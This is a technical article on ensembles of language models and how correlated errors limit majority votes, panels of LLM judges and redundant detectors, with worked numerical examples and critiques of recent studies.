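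Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite this result as the reason all ensembles work. In this form it holds only for squared error and the ordinary mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and the predictions are 10, 13 and 13. The members' average squared error is 6. The mean, 12, has a squared error of 4, but the median, 13, has a squared error of 9, so an ensemble that used the median would do worse than its average member.

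Spread reduces the error only if the members' average error stays the same, and the easiest way to increase spread is to use worse models. So the decomposition also doesn't imply that a team should make its models disagree as much as possible. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger neural networks at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks performed better because its members were better.

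### Why the guarantee fails for right-or-wrong scoring

Squared error is convex, so the penalty for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their separate penalties. The Brier score and the log score are convex too. Mattei and Garreau (2023) use this property in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* to show that an ensemble that averages its members' predictions does at least as well as its members do on average, on any convex score.

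Right-or-wrong scoring isn't convex, because a tiny change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. The mean is 0.433, so the ensemble picks the wrong answer.

| | Average member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 0% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.377 | 0.321 |
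| Log score (lower is better) | 1.108 | 0.836 |

The ensemble improves on both probability scores and fails on accuracy, all on the same case.

Disagreement can also help or hurt a vote depending on which answer is correct. If two models say yes and one says no, the vote is yes. When yes is correct, the vote scores 100% and the members average 67%. When no is correct, the vote scores 0% and the members average 33%. The disagreement is the same in both cases, but the vote scores 33 points above the members' average in the first and 33 points below it in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong scoring, no measure of disagreement that ignores the correct answer can give the difference between an ensemble's score and the average score of its members, however their answers are combined.

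For convex scores, Mattei and Garreau prove the stronger result that adding members never makes the expected score worse. The members must be interchangeable, meaning that nobody has reason beforehand to treat one differently from another. Adding a copy of an existing member can make the score worse because it gives that member double weight.

They illustrated the difference with a neural network that classified images of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless growth. They created the members by randomly switching off different parts of the network. As they added members, the average log score steadily improved, but accuracy had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the images it would get wrong. The table of repeated runs above shows the same pattern. Mattei's lecture slides, *Ensembles in machine learning*, similarly describe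 ensembles of neural networks as excellent on the log score and less impressive on accuracy.

### Calibration after averaging

A better Brier or log score doesn't guarantee better calibration. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally common. Each model is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, so each is perfectly calibrated. Their errors are independent. When all three agree, their average confidence is 80%, but they are right 98.5% of the time (0.512 ÷ 0.520). When they split two to one, the ensemble gives the majority answer a probability of 60% (the mean of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2), but that answer is right 80% of the time. The table also shows what happens if the same models always state 95%.

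| Confidence each member states | When all agree | When they split | ECE of each member | ECE of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% stated, 98.5% right | 60% stated, 80% right | 0 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 95% stated, 98.5% right | 65% stated, 80% right | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Averaging made the calibrated models underconfident. It improved the calibration of the overconfident ones, though it left them mildly underconfident. The Brier score of the calibrated models still improved, from 0.16 to 0.12, because the ensemble's confidence separated safer answers from riskier ones.

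These results depend on the three models making independent errors. If the models were copies of one another, they would always agree, and averaging would not change the calibration.

Multiplying the odds is another way to combine probabilities. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so three models that agree give 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and a two-to-one split gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Both results are correct for the independent models, but for three copies this method gives 98.5% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time. Evaluators should therefore measure calibration on the ensemble's own outputs and fit any correction on separate cases.

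### When a vote beats its best member

A vote beats its best member only if it outscores the average member by more than the best member does. The vote beat its best member in one recent study but not in another.

| | Average member | Majority vote | Best member | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| 21 judges of product data | 88.0% | 95.0% | 92.1% | not reported |

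In the Colombian law study, the best member scored 16 points above the average member, while the vote scored only 9.7 points above it. Four of the 15 models scored higher than the vote. Manrique and colleagues identified the best model from the same 305 questions that they used to score the vote, so its score could be slightly inflated. Their written-answer questions can be used to choose a model on separate data. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correctness on those and scored 85.9% on the multiple-choice questions, only about five more correct answers than the vote. Choosing one model this way would therefore have roughly matched the ensemble at much lower cost.

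Each question had four options, so an ideal selector choosing among the answers of 15 random guessers would score about 98.7%, slightly more than the 98.4% it scored with the real models. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but that doesn't follow from a score that random guessers could match. The real models clearly knew far more than random guessers, but we can't tell from this score how much more. The paper also concludes that no unsupervised rule can recover the right answers. The data don't establish this either, because a vote that gave the stronger models more weight might have recovered more of them.

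The product-data study, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), used language models to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Its 21 judges, drawn from seven model families with three prompts each, labelled 12,726 products in four languages. The panel beat every individual judge. This was easier than it was for the panel on Colombian law, because the best judge was only about four points above the average.

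The size of the panel's lead is uncertain. Human experts decided the correct label only when the vote disagreed with the label from the program that generated the data. In the other 88.9% of cases, the researchers accepted the shared label, so the vote was right by definition. They audited 400 of those cases and estimated that 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong. Counting those errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's score could rise or fall, depending on whether it made the same mistakes. It would overtake the panel if it had been right on most of them, which is unlikely for a judge that usually agrees with the panel.

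Varying the models mattered more than varying the prompts. Three judges from different model families averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family with different prompts. Even the mixed panels of three didn't beat the best single judge on average, while panels of nine from three families reached 93.7%. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Earlier work on panels of language-model judges compared the panel with a large model outside it, rather than with the panel's own members. According to Scarinci and colleagues, Verga and colleagues showed in 2024 that several smaller, diverse models could match one large judge. This helps someone choosing between the two, but a panel can match the large model without beating its own best member.

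### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Ensembles should do well on numerical estimates, because a guess that is too high can cancel one that is too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee a conference's attendees drank. The study collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, in teams of up to 30 runs of the same model. It measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

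They split each error into three parts: the model's overall bias, μ; an error that all its runs share on that question; and a remainder that varies from run to run. If A is the variance of the shared error across questions and B is the average variance of the remainder, a team of N runs has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N.

Adding runs shrinks only the last term. In the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so even infinitely many runs would remove less than a tenth of that variance. On the study's main measure, the absolute error capped at five orders of magnitude, teams of 30 had lower error than a single run by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the errors on each question had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

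Averaging failed because a model's runs tended to miss in the same direction. The runs were independent only in the sense that, once this shared error was removed, their remaining errors on the same question were almost uncorrelated. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but that explained only about 17% of the shared error. Removing the suspect questions changed the average error by only about 5%, so faults in the answer key weren't the main cause either.

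Mixing different models helped more. Across 4,928 mixtures, the median improvement over the average of the members' own teams was 6.3%, but no mixture did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič report in their study of voting that a mixed team of five similarly sized models did outperform its members on Fermi questions. Mixtures probably have a better chance of beating their best member when no member is far ahead. Both studies used fairly small models, mostly without extended reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems.

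Letting the agents discuss their estimates didn't remove the shared error. After three rounds of debate in teams of five, the typical spread of answers fell by 93%, while the variance of the shared error changed by a median of less than 1%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents ended with exactly the same number on half or more of the questions.

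## Measuring how often models fail together

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Each model gets 200 wrong, and both are wrong on 80. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions (20% of 20%), so they fail together twice as often as expected from their accuracy alone. On 48 of the 80 shared errors, they choose the same wrong option. Evaluators can turn these counts into several scores.

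### Measures for two models

The correlation of errors, written φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation between two columns in which 1 means wrong and 0 means right. If the models' error rates are a and b, and both are wrong on a share c of the cases, then

φ = (c − ab) ÷ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

In the example, φ is (0.08 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.25. φ is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same cases. It can't reach 1 if their error rates differ. If one model fails on 10% of cases and another on 30%, φ is at most 0.51, even when the second fails on every case the first does. A low φ can therefore mean that the models differ in accuracy rather than in the kinds of cases that are hard for them.

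φ takes no account of which wrong answers the models give. For that, evaluators can use the rate of agreement when both models are wrong, which is 48 ÷ 80 = 60% in the example. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so two models that shared a single error and gave the same answer to it would score 100%. It is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match.

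Chance-adjusted similarity covers right and wrong answers together. It usually takes the form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two models are both right on 680 questions and give the same wrong answer on 48, so they agree on 72.8%. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, they would agree on 65.3% (the 64% both get right, plus a third of the 4% both get wrong). The adjusted similarity is 0.22.

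*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of this kind, CAPA. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, CAPA corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. CAPA is a good choice when those probabilities are available, but many commercial models return only an answer.

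### Measures for a whole ensemble

The effective number of votes, n_eff, converts correlation into a number of independent members. Suppose k members have the same error rate, each error indicator has variance v, and the average correlation between members is ρ. The share of members that are wrong on a case then has variance

(v ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For n independent members the variance would be v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives

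n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.25, three members count as two independent votes and nine members count as three. Adding more members can't raise n_eff above 1 ÷ ρ, which is four votes here.

The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of cases on which every member is wrong. The ideal selector fails only on those cases, so its accuracy is 1 − β. Adding members never raises β, so comparing β between ensembles of different sizes is misleading.

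β also needs a baseline. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them with ten options. All 37 models were wrong on 160 questions, or about 1.3%. That may look like a large shared blind spot, but 37 models guessing at random among ten options would all be wrong on 2.0% of questions (0.9 to the 37th power).

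A synchronised failure is a case on which every member of an ensemble gives the same wrong output. Such cases were rare in Bradley's data. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. Six of those seven questions were faulty, because the listed answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

On the rest of the 160 questions, the models still tended to choose the same wrong options. If they had chosen wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across questions.

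### Why pairwise figures are not enough

Evaluators often report only the average correlation between pairs of models. As the ten-case table showed, pairwise counts don't determine the accuracy of a vote. They don't determine β either. Suppose three models each err on 20% of cases, and each pair errs together on 8%. The shared errors could involve exactly two models at a time, or all three.

| | Errors shared by exactly two models | Errors shared by all three models |
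|---|---|---|
| All three right | 64% | 56% |
| Exactly one wrong | 12% | 36% |
| Exactly two wrong | 24% | 0% |
| All three wrong (β) | 0% | 8% |
| φ for each pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| n_eff | 2 | 2 |
| Majority-vote error | 24% | 8% |
| Ideal selector's error | 0% | 8% |

Every pairwise figure is the same in both columns, and so is n_eff, which depends only on pairs. But the vote errs three times as often when β is 0 as when β is 8%. Under these conditions, the vote's error rate is 24% − 2β, so it falls as β rises. This happens because the total number of pairwise overlaps is fixed. A case that all three models miss accounts for three overlaps but only one vote error, while the same three overlaps produce three errors if they come from three cases that only two models miss.

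β therefore limits what an ideal selector could achieve, but doesn't predict how a vote will do. A team with a reliable way to check answers should look at β. For a majority vote, the relevant figure is the share of cases on which more than half the members are wrong, or, with more than two possible answers, the share on which a wrong answer gets the most votes. Both are easy to count from the full table of results.

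### Why separately built systems fail together

Correlated errors don't require copying or a common supplier. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly built system fails on case x. Two systems built separately both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this gives

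P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The term (average of θ)² is the rate at which both systems would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so two such systems fail together more often than that unless every case is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of cases and 0.5 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 5.9%, so if two systems failed independently, they would both fail on 0.35% of cases. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%.

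| Systems | All fail, if errors were independent | All fail, given the hard cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.021% | 1.25% | 61 |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.31% | about 4,400 |

The error correlation between any two of these systems is 0.39, although their failures on any given case are independent. A majority vote of three would err on 5.0% of cases, barely below the 5.9% of a single system, compared with 1.0% if errors were independent overall.

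Knight and Leveson ran the best-known early test of whether separately written programs fail independently in 1986. Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version ran on a million inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of inputs. This was far more overlap than independent failures would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

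The formula assumes that both systems come from the same pool of possible designs. If they come from different methods, with failure probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), the joint failure rate exceeds the rate expected under independence by the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. This covariance could be zero, or negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Diversity can therefore reduce joint failures in principle, but whether it does so for language models depends on how different the available models are.

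### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured agreement when both models are wrong, using two public leaderboards.

| | Smaller leaderboard (HELM) | Larger leaderboard (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | mostly 10 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
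| Agreement from random wrong choices | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random | 97.5% | 100% |

Having the same developer explained little of this. On the larger leaderboard, it added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model was associated with a larger increase, about 5.5 points.

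Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The study acknowledges that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are close to the right one. Faulty answer keys could also produce part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two strong models both give the true answer to those questions. If each model is marked wrong on 5% of questions overall, the faulty questions make up two fifths of its apparent errors, and the models agree on every one. For two models marked wrong on 40% of questions, the same faults would make up only one twentieth of each model's apparent errors.

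Shared errors also bias results when a language model does the grading. If the grader and the tested model make the same mistake, the grader marks it as correct. The study tested this by using the most accurate model from each company as the answer key. These graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A β measured with such a grader will tend to be too low, because the grader will mark as correct some errors that every member makes.

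### A panel of nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as the correct one.

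The nine judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Their average error correlation was 0.391, which gives an n_eff of 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise n_eff above 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, but independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item.

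The nine judges' vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost exactly the same as the best single judge. If the judges had voted independently with the same average accuracy, the vote would have scored 87% if the wrong votes all fell on one label, or 94% if they split evenly between two. Kohli's simulation also gives 94%.

The accuracy of unanimous verdicts is probably the most useful figure in the study, because people often treat such verdicts as settled. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges would have been right on about 99.98% of the items they agreed on. Unanimity was still informative, because accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. The 29 wrong unanimous verdicts give a synchronised failure rate of 2.9% over the whole test.

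Kohli found similar results on other material: n_eff was 2.35 and 2.48 on two more sets of sentence pairs, and 1.99 on a task in which the judges chose the better of two responses. The vote on that last task was right 92.7% of the time, so a highly accurate panel can have as few independent votes as a less accurate one.

Kohli recommends caution whenever n_eff is less than half the number of judges. That rule penalises large panels. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges count as 1.68 independent votes and pass, while five count as 1.95 and fail. The five are rejected even though they provide more information. Reporting n_eff itself, along with the accuracy of unanimous verdicts, avoids this problem.

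### Testing the control for difficulty

The judges might fail together because some items are hard for all of them, or because they have learned the same biases. The harm to someone relying on the vote is the same, but the remedy may differ. A team can send hard items to a person, while shared biases call for a different kind of model.

To separate the two explanations, Kohli sorted the items into three bins by how much the human labellers had disagreed. Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors within each bin, which kept the judge's error rate in that bin but removed any link to the other judges' errors there. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the original 0.391. Kohli concludes that item difficulty can't account for the correlation.

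This conclusion is too strong, because the test controls for difficulty only as far as the bins capture it. In the θ example above, difficulty produces the whole correlation of 0.39. If every bin had the same share of hard cases, shuffling within bins would reduce that correlation to about zero, and we would wrongly conclude that something other than difficulty produced the whole correlation.

Kohli's bins seem to miss much of the difficulty that the judges faced. They are based on disagreement among people, which was only loosely related to disagreement among the judges (a rank correlation of 0.30). Finer bins also explained more. With three bins, difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the simulated accuracy of independent judges. With ten bins, it accounted for 13.5%, and for up to 34% across the three sets of sentence pairs. Kohli also points out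 that n_eff was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, but those items could still be hard for language models.

The wrong answers are better evidence of shared habits. Each item has three possible labels, two of them wrong. If all nine judges got an item wrong and each picked a wrong label at random, they would all choose the same one about once in 256 items. They did so on 29 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong. On 26 of the 51, most judges answered "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only about a sixth of the test.

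Even so, part of this overlap may come from ambiguous items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the test where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human labellers had chosen the same wrong label as the panel. On 22 of the items, no label had the support of half the labellers, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong.

Kohli estimates that a human panel would have an n_eff of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. This may be too high because Kohli simulated people by drawing labels at random from the pooled answers to each item, which makes the simulated people independent on every item. Real people who share a misconception could be more correlated.

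### Predicting the all-wrong rate from pairs

β is hard to estimate because cases on which every model fails are rare. It would be convenient to predict it from pairwise figures, which need less data, but that takes an assumption about how errors combine in larger groups. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which works as follows:

1. For each case, give every model a hidden score drawn from a bell curve.
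2. Count a model as wrong if its score falls below a cutoff, set so that the model's error rate matches the real one.
3. Correlate the hidden scores of each pair, so that both models are wrong as often as they are in the real data.
4. Simulate many cases and count how often every model is wrong.

The correlation between hidden scores, known as the tetrachoric correlation, is usually larger than φ. For the two models at the start of this section, φ is 0.25 and the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.44. Using φ in its place in the copula makes joint failures look far more surprising than they are.

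Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested the copula against real errors. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 yes-or-no questions and gave them to 12 models. The average hidden correlation was 0.55. The distribution of how many models were wrong on each question closely matched the one the copula predicted.

The copula was fitted and checked on the same questions. This guarantees a match for pairs of models but not for larger groups, so the match for larger groups is evidence for the copula. But that evidence is mainly a pair of histograms, where a small mismatch in the rarest outcomes would be easy to miss.

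Chen (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the all-wrong rate in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a single-author preprint covering 67 models from 21 providers. On the 330 competition maths problems for which every model had a result, all 67 were wrong on 17, so β was 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a copula that allows for more extreme joint failures predicted 2.6%.

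Chen also shows how much the choice of correlation affects the predicted β. The average φ was 0.53 and the average hidden correlation was 0.78. A simplified copula with one correlation for all pairs predicted a β of 2.1% from the hidden correlation but only 0.16% from φ. The real figure was about 2.5 times the first prediction and 32 times the second. Chen reports having mistakenly used φ in an earlier version of the analysis.

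The proposed explanation is that a small share of problems, π, defeats every model, while on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. For m models,

β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

If π is 5% and α is 20%, β is 5.8% for three models and 5.0% for ten, and it never falls below 5%. But in a Gaussian copula, β shrinks towards zero as models are added, unless their hidden scores are perfectly correlated. The gap between the two should therefore widen as the pool grows. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, β matched the prediction for pairs and rose to about 2.5 times the prediction for the full pool.

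This result rests on only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A β of 2.3% would have meant seven or eight all-wrong problems, so the excess is only nine or ten. If that many of the 17 had faulty answer keys, or answers in a form that the grading program couldn't read, the excess would disappear. This is a realistic worry, given what Bradley found about questions that nearly every model answers the same wrong way. An early version of Chen's grading program also misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, though Chen corrected this and regraded all the outputs.

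A smaller problem was that the correlations Chen estimated pair by pair were not consistent with one another, so Chen had to adjust them before using them in the copula. The adjustment lowered the average hidden correlation from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably made the predicted β a little too low.

Chen found the same kind of excess on two other tests, although these results also rest on few cases. On a harder set of maths problems, all 67 models were wrong on 13 of 298. On a set of programming problems, all 18 models that attempted it were wrong on 5 of 63.

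The format of the questions greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On a multiple-choice science test, at least one of the 52 models with complete results answered each of the 130 questions correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models in the test were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. The lack of shared failures on the multiple-choice test is weak evidence of knowledge, since 52 random guessers would almost never all miss a question with four options. The 12.7% is also uncertain, because a panel of five language models graded the written answers. These graders mostly agreed with one another, but Kohli's results show that agreement among language models is a poor substitute for a correct answer key.

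The two copula studies are probably compatible. Turkmen and colleagues used only 12 models and yes-or-no questions, on which a guess is right half the time. The excess Chen found appeared on open-ended questions and grew with the number of models. A copula may be good enough for a small panel on yes-or-no questions, but for a large pool or open-ended work, counting the all-wrong cases directly and reading each one is safer.

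Turkmen and colleagues' mathematics gives another example in which β and the majority vote's error differ. For equally accurate models with the same hidden correlation between every pair, they derive the lowest error that any number of models can reach. With 80% accuracy and a hidden correlation of 0.55, that limit is 12.8%. As the number of models grows, the majority vote's error approaches this limit while β approaches zero. At least one model would almost always have the right answer, but on about one question in eight the correct models would be in the minority.

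Even when β leaves plenty of room for improvement, a team may not be able to achieve it. On the maths problems, Chen's best model scored 83.6%, while an ideal selector would have scored 94.8%. On another set of questions, Chen tested four routers, which are programs that choose which model should answer each question. The best router closed only 9% of the gap between the best model and the ideal selector, and the uncertainty range for that figure included zero.

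### Trying to make the voters differ

Correlated errors limit how much voting helps, so an obvious remedy is to make the voters approach the problem in different ways. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. One model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted each problem eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. Normally all eight attempts used the same instructions. In the mixed versions, the model was instructed on some attempts to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it.

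| Instructions | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Same for all eight attempts | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| Five standard, three different | 40 |
| Three standard, five different | 40 |
| Two attempts with each of four approaches | 38 |

The 21 standard runs scored between 34 and 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so all three mixed scores are well within the normal variation. These scores make a large benefit unlikely, but they can't rule out a gain or loss of one or two problems. They don't support Nitarach's claim that more diversity steadily made the results worse.

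Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, so different instructions had nothing to fix. The evidence is a set of 19 correlation estimates, all of them negative. But the formula makes them negative whatever the data. If v of N attempts at a problem are right and p = v ÷ N, it estimates the correlation as

[v(v − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1)) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)].

Substituting v = Np reduces this to −1 ÷ (N − 1). The result is always −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, as long as at least one attempt is right and one is wrong. Estimating p separately for each problem is a mistake because it removes the differences in difficulty that cause the correlation.

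Other figures in the same paper show that the attempts were strongly correlated. A single attempt was right about 69% of the time. If attempts failed independently across all problems, 20 attempts would almost never all be wrong. But according to the competition's organisers, at least one of 20 attempts was right on only about 45.5 of the 50 problems, which puts β at about 9%. With 100 attempts, β fell to about 2%. The model could solve most of the hard problems occasionally, but not often enough for the right answer to win a vote.

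Kohli also found that rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and sampling more randomly each had little effect on n_eff, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered n_eff to 1.94.

Using different models is more likely to help, but whether they come from the same developer doesn't reliably predict how correlated they are. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. The developer mattered more in Turkmen and colleagues' study, where hidden correlations on the medical questions were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between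 models from different families.

Chen compared three attempts by the best model with one attempt each by three different models of similar accuracy. The different models' errors were less correlated (0.42 against 0.80), and their vote was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Their vote was more accurate in all 60 ways Chen split the data, by 1 to 5 points. On the competition maths problems, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

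Turkmen and colleagues compared ways of choosing models for the medical questions. A rule that rewarded accuracy and penalised any overlap with the models already chosen soon picked two models with accuracies of only 66% and 67%, and the ensemble's error levelled off at about 17.3%. Taking the five most accurate models gave an error of 17.0%. Their own method adds whichever model provides the most new information about the correct answer. It chose five models from four developers, all with accuracies of at least 73%, and reduced the error to 16.3%.

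## How the combination rule changes misses, false alarms and failures in a chain

Choosing models whose errors overlap less can improve an ensemble, and so can changing the combination rule, which needs no new models. The rule matters most when the system can fail in two ways with different consequences. For example, a detector can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and a rule that reduces one of these errors often increases the other.

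### Either alarm or both

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alarm on 90% of dangerous cases, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it raises no alarm on 95% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, the detector misses 10 of them and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900.

Suppose the system adds a second detector with the same rates, and its errors are independent of the first detector's among both dangerous and safe cases. If the system raises an alarm when either detector does, it misses a dangerous case only when both detectors miss it, which happens in one dangerous case in 100 (10% of 10%). But it raises no alarm on a safe case only when neither detector does (95% of 95%, or 90.25%), so it raises about 965 false alarms. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm has the opposite effect, with more misses and fewer false alarms than a single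 detector.

| Rule | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| One detector | 10 | 495 | 95.0% |
| Alarm if either of two does | 1 | 965 | 90.3% |
| Alarm only if both of two do | 19 | 25 | 99.6% |
| Alarm if at least two of three do | 3 | 72 | 99.3% |

The both-alarm rule has the highest accuracy, although it misses more dangerous cases than any other rule that uses the detectors. A system that never raised an alarm would also have a higher accuracy than a single detector. There are 99 safe cases for every dangerous one, so accuracy here depends mostly on the number of false alarms.

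Compared with one detector, the either-alarm rule avoids nine misses and adds about 470 false alarms, or about 52 for each miss avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Many single detectors can also catch more of the dangerous cases if their operators lower the alarm threshold, so a fair test compares the pair with one detector set to give the same number of false alarms.

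False alarms increase quickly as detectors are added under the either-alarm rule. With ten independent detectors of this kind, about 40% of safe cases would set off at least one. A majority vote of three produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one detector, but only because the errors in this example are independent.

### When the detectors miss the same cases

If the two detectors miss the same 10 dangerous cases, the either-alarm rule also misses those 10, so the second detector catches no additional cases. If their false alarms are still independent, the pair is worse than one detector because it raises 965 false alarms instead of 495. The overlap improves the both-alarm rule, which now misses 10 cases instead of 19. This matches the number one detector misses, and the rule still raises only 25 false alarms, compared with 495 for one detector.

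The misses under the two rules always add up to the total of the detectors' separate misses, which is 20 here. A case that only one detector misses is a miss only under the both-alarm rule, while a case that both detectors miss is a miss under both rules. The both-alarm rule therefore has 19 misses and the other rule has 1 when the detectors' misses are independent. Each rule has 10 when the misses coincide, and the totals are 20 and 0 when they never overlap. False alarms add up in the same way, and the 965 and 25 under the two rules equal the detectors' separate totals of 495 each.

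The error correlation across all cases can hide this problem. When the detectors share every miss but their false alarms are independent, φ over the 10,000 cases is only 0.02, because false alarms far outnumber misses. Evaluators should measure the overlap on dangerous cases separately. A random sample of 200 cases would contain about two dangerous ones, so the test set probably needs more of them. Evaluators then have to recalculate accuracy and the number of false alarms for the share of dangerous cases expected in real use.

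### Chains and backups

A chain succeeds only if every step succeeds. If five steps each succeed on 95% of cases and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds on 77.4% (0.95 to the fifth power). Without independence, its success rate can range from 75%, if no two steps fail on the same case, to 95%, if all five fail on the same cases.

For m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the general limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, are

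max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The lower limit soon becomes useless in a long chain. With 20 steps at 95%, it is 0, while multiplying the rates gives 36%.

A set of backups fails only when every member fails. If five backups each fail on 5% of cases, they would all fail together about once in 3.2 million cases if their failures were independent, but they could all fail together as often as once in 20. Assuming independence can therefore understate the five-step chain's failure rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, but it can understate the failure rate of five backups by a factor of 160,000.

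For two components with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + C

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + C,

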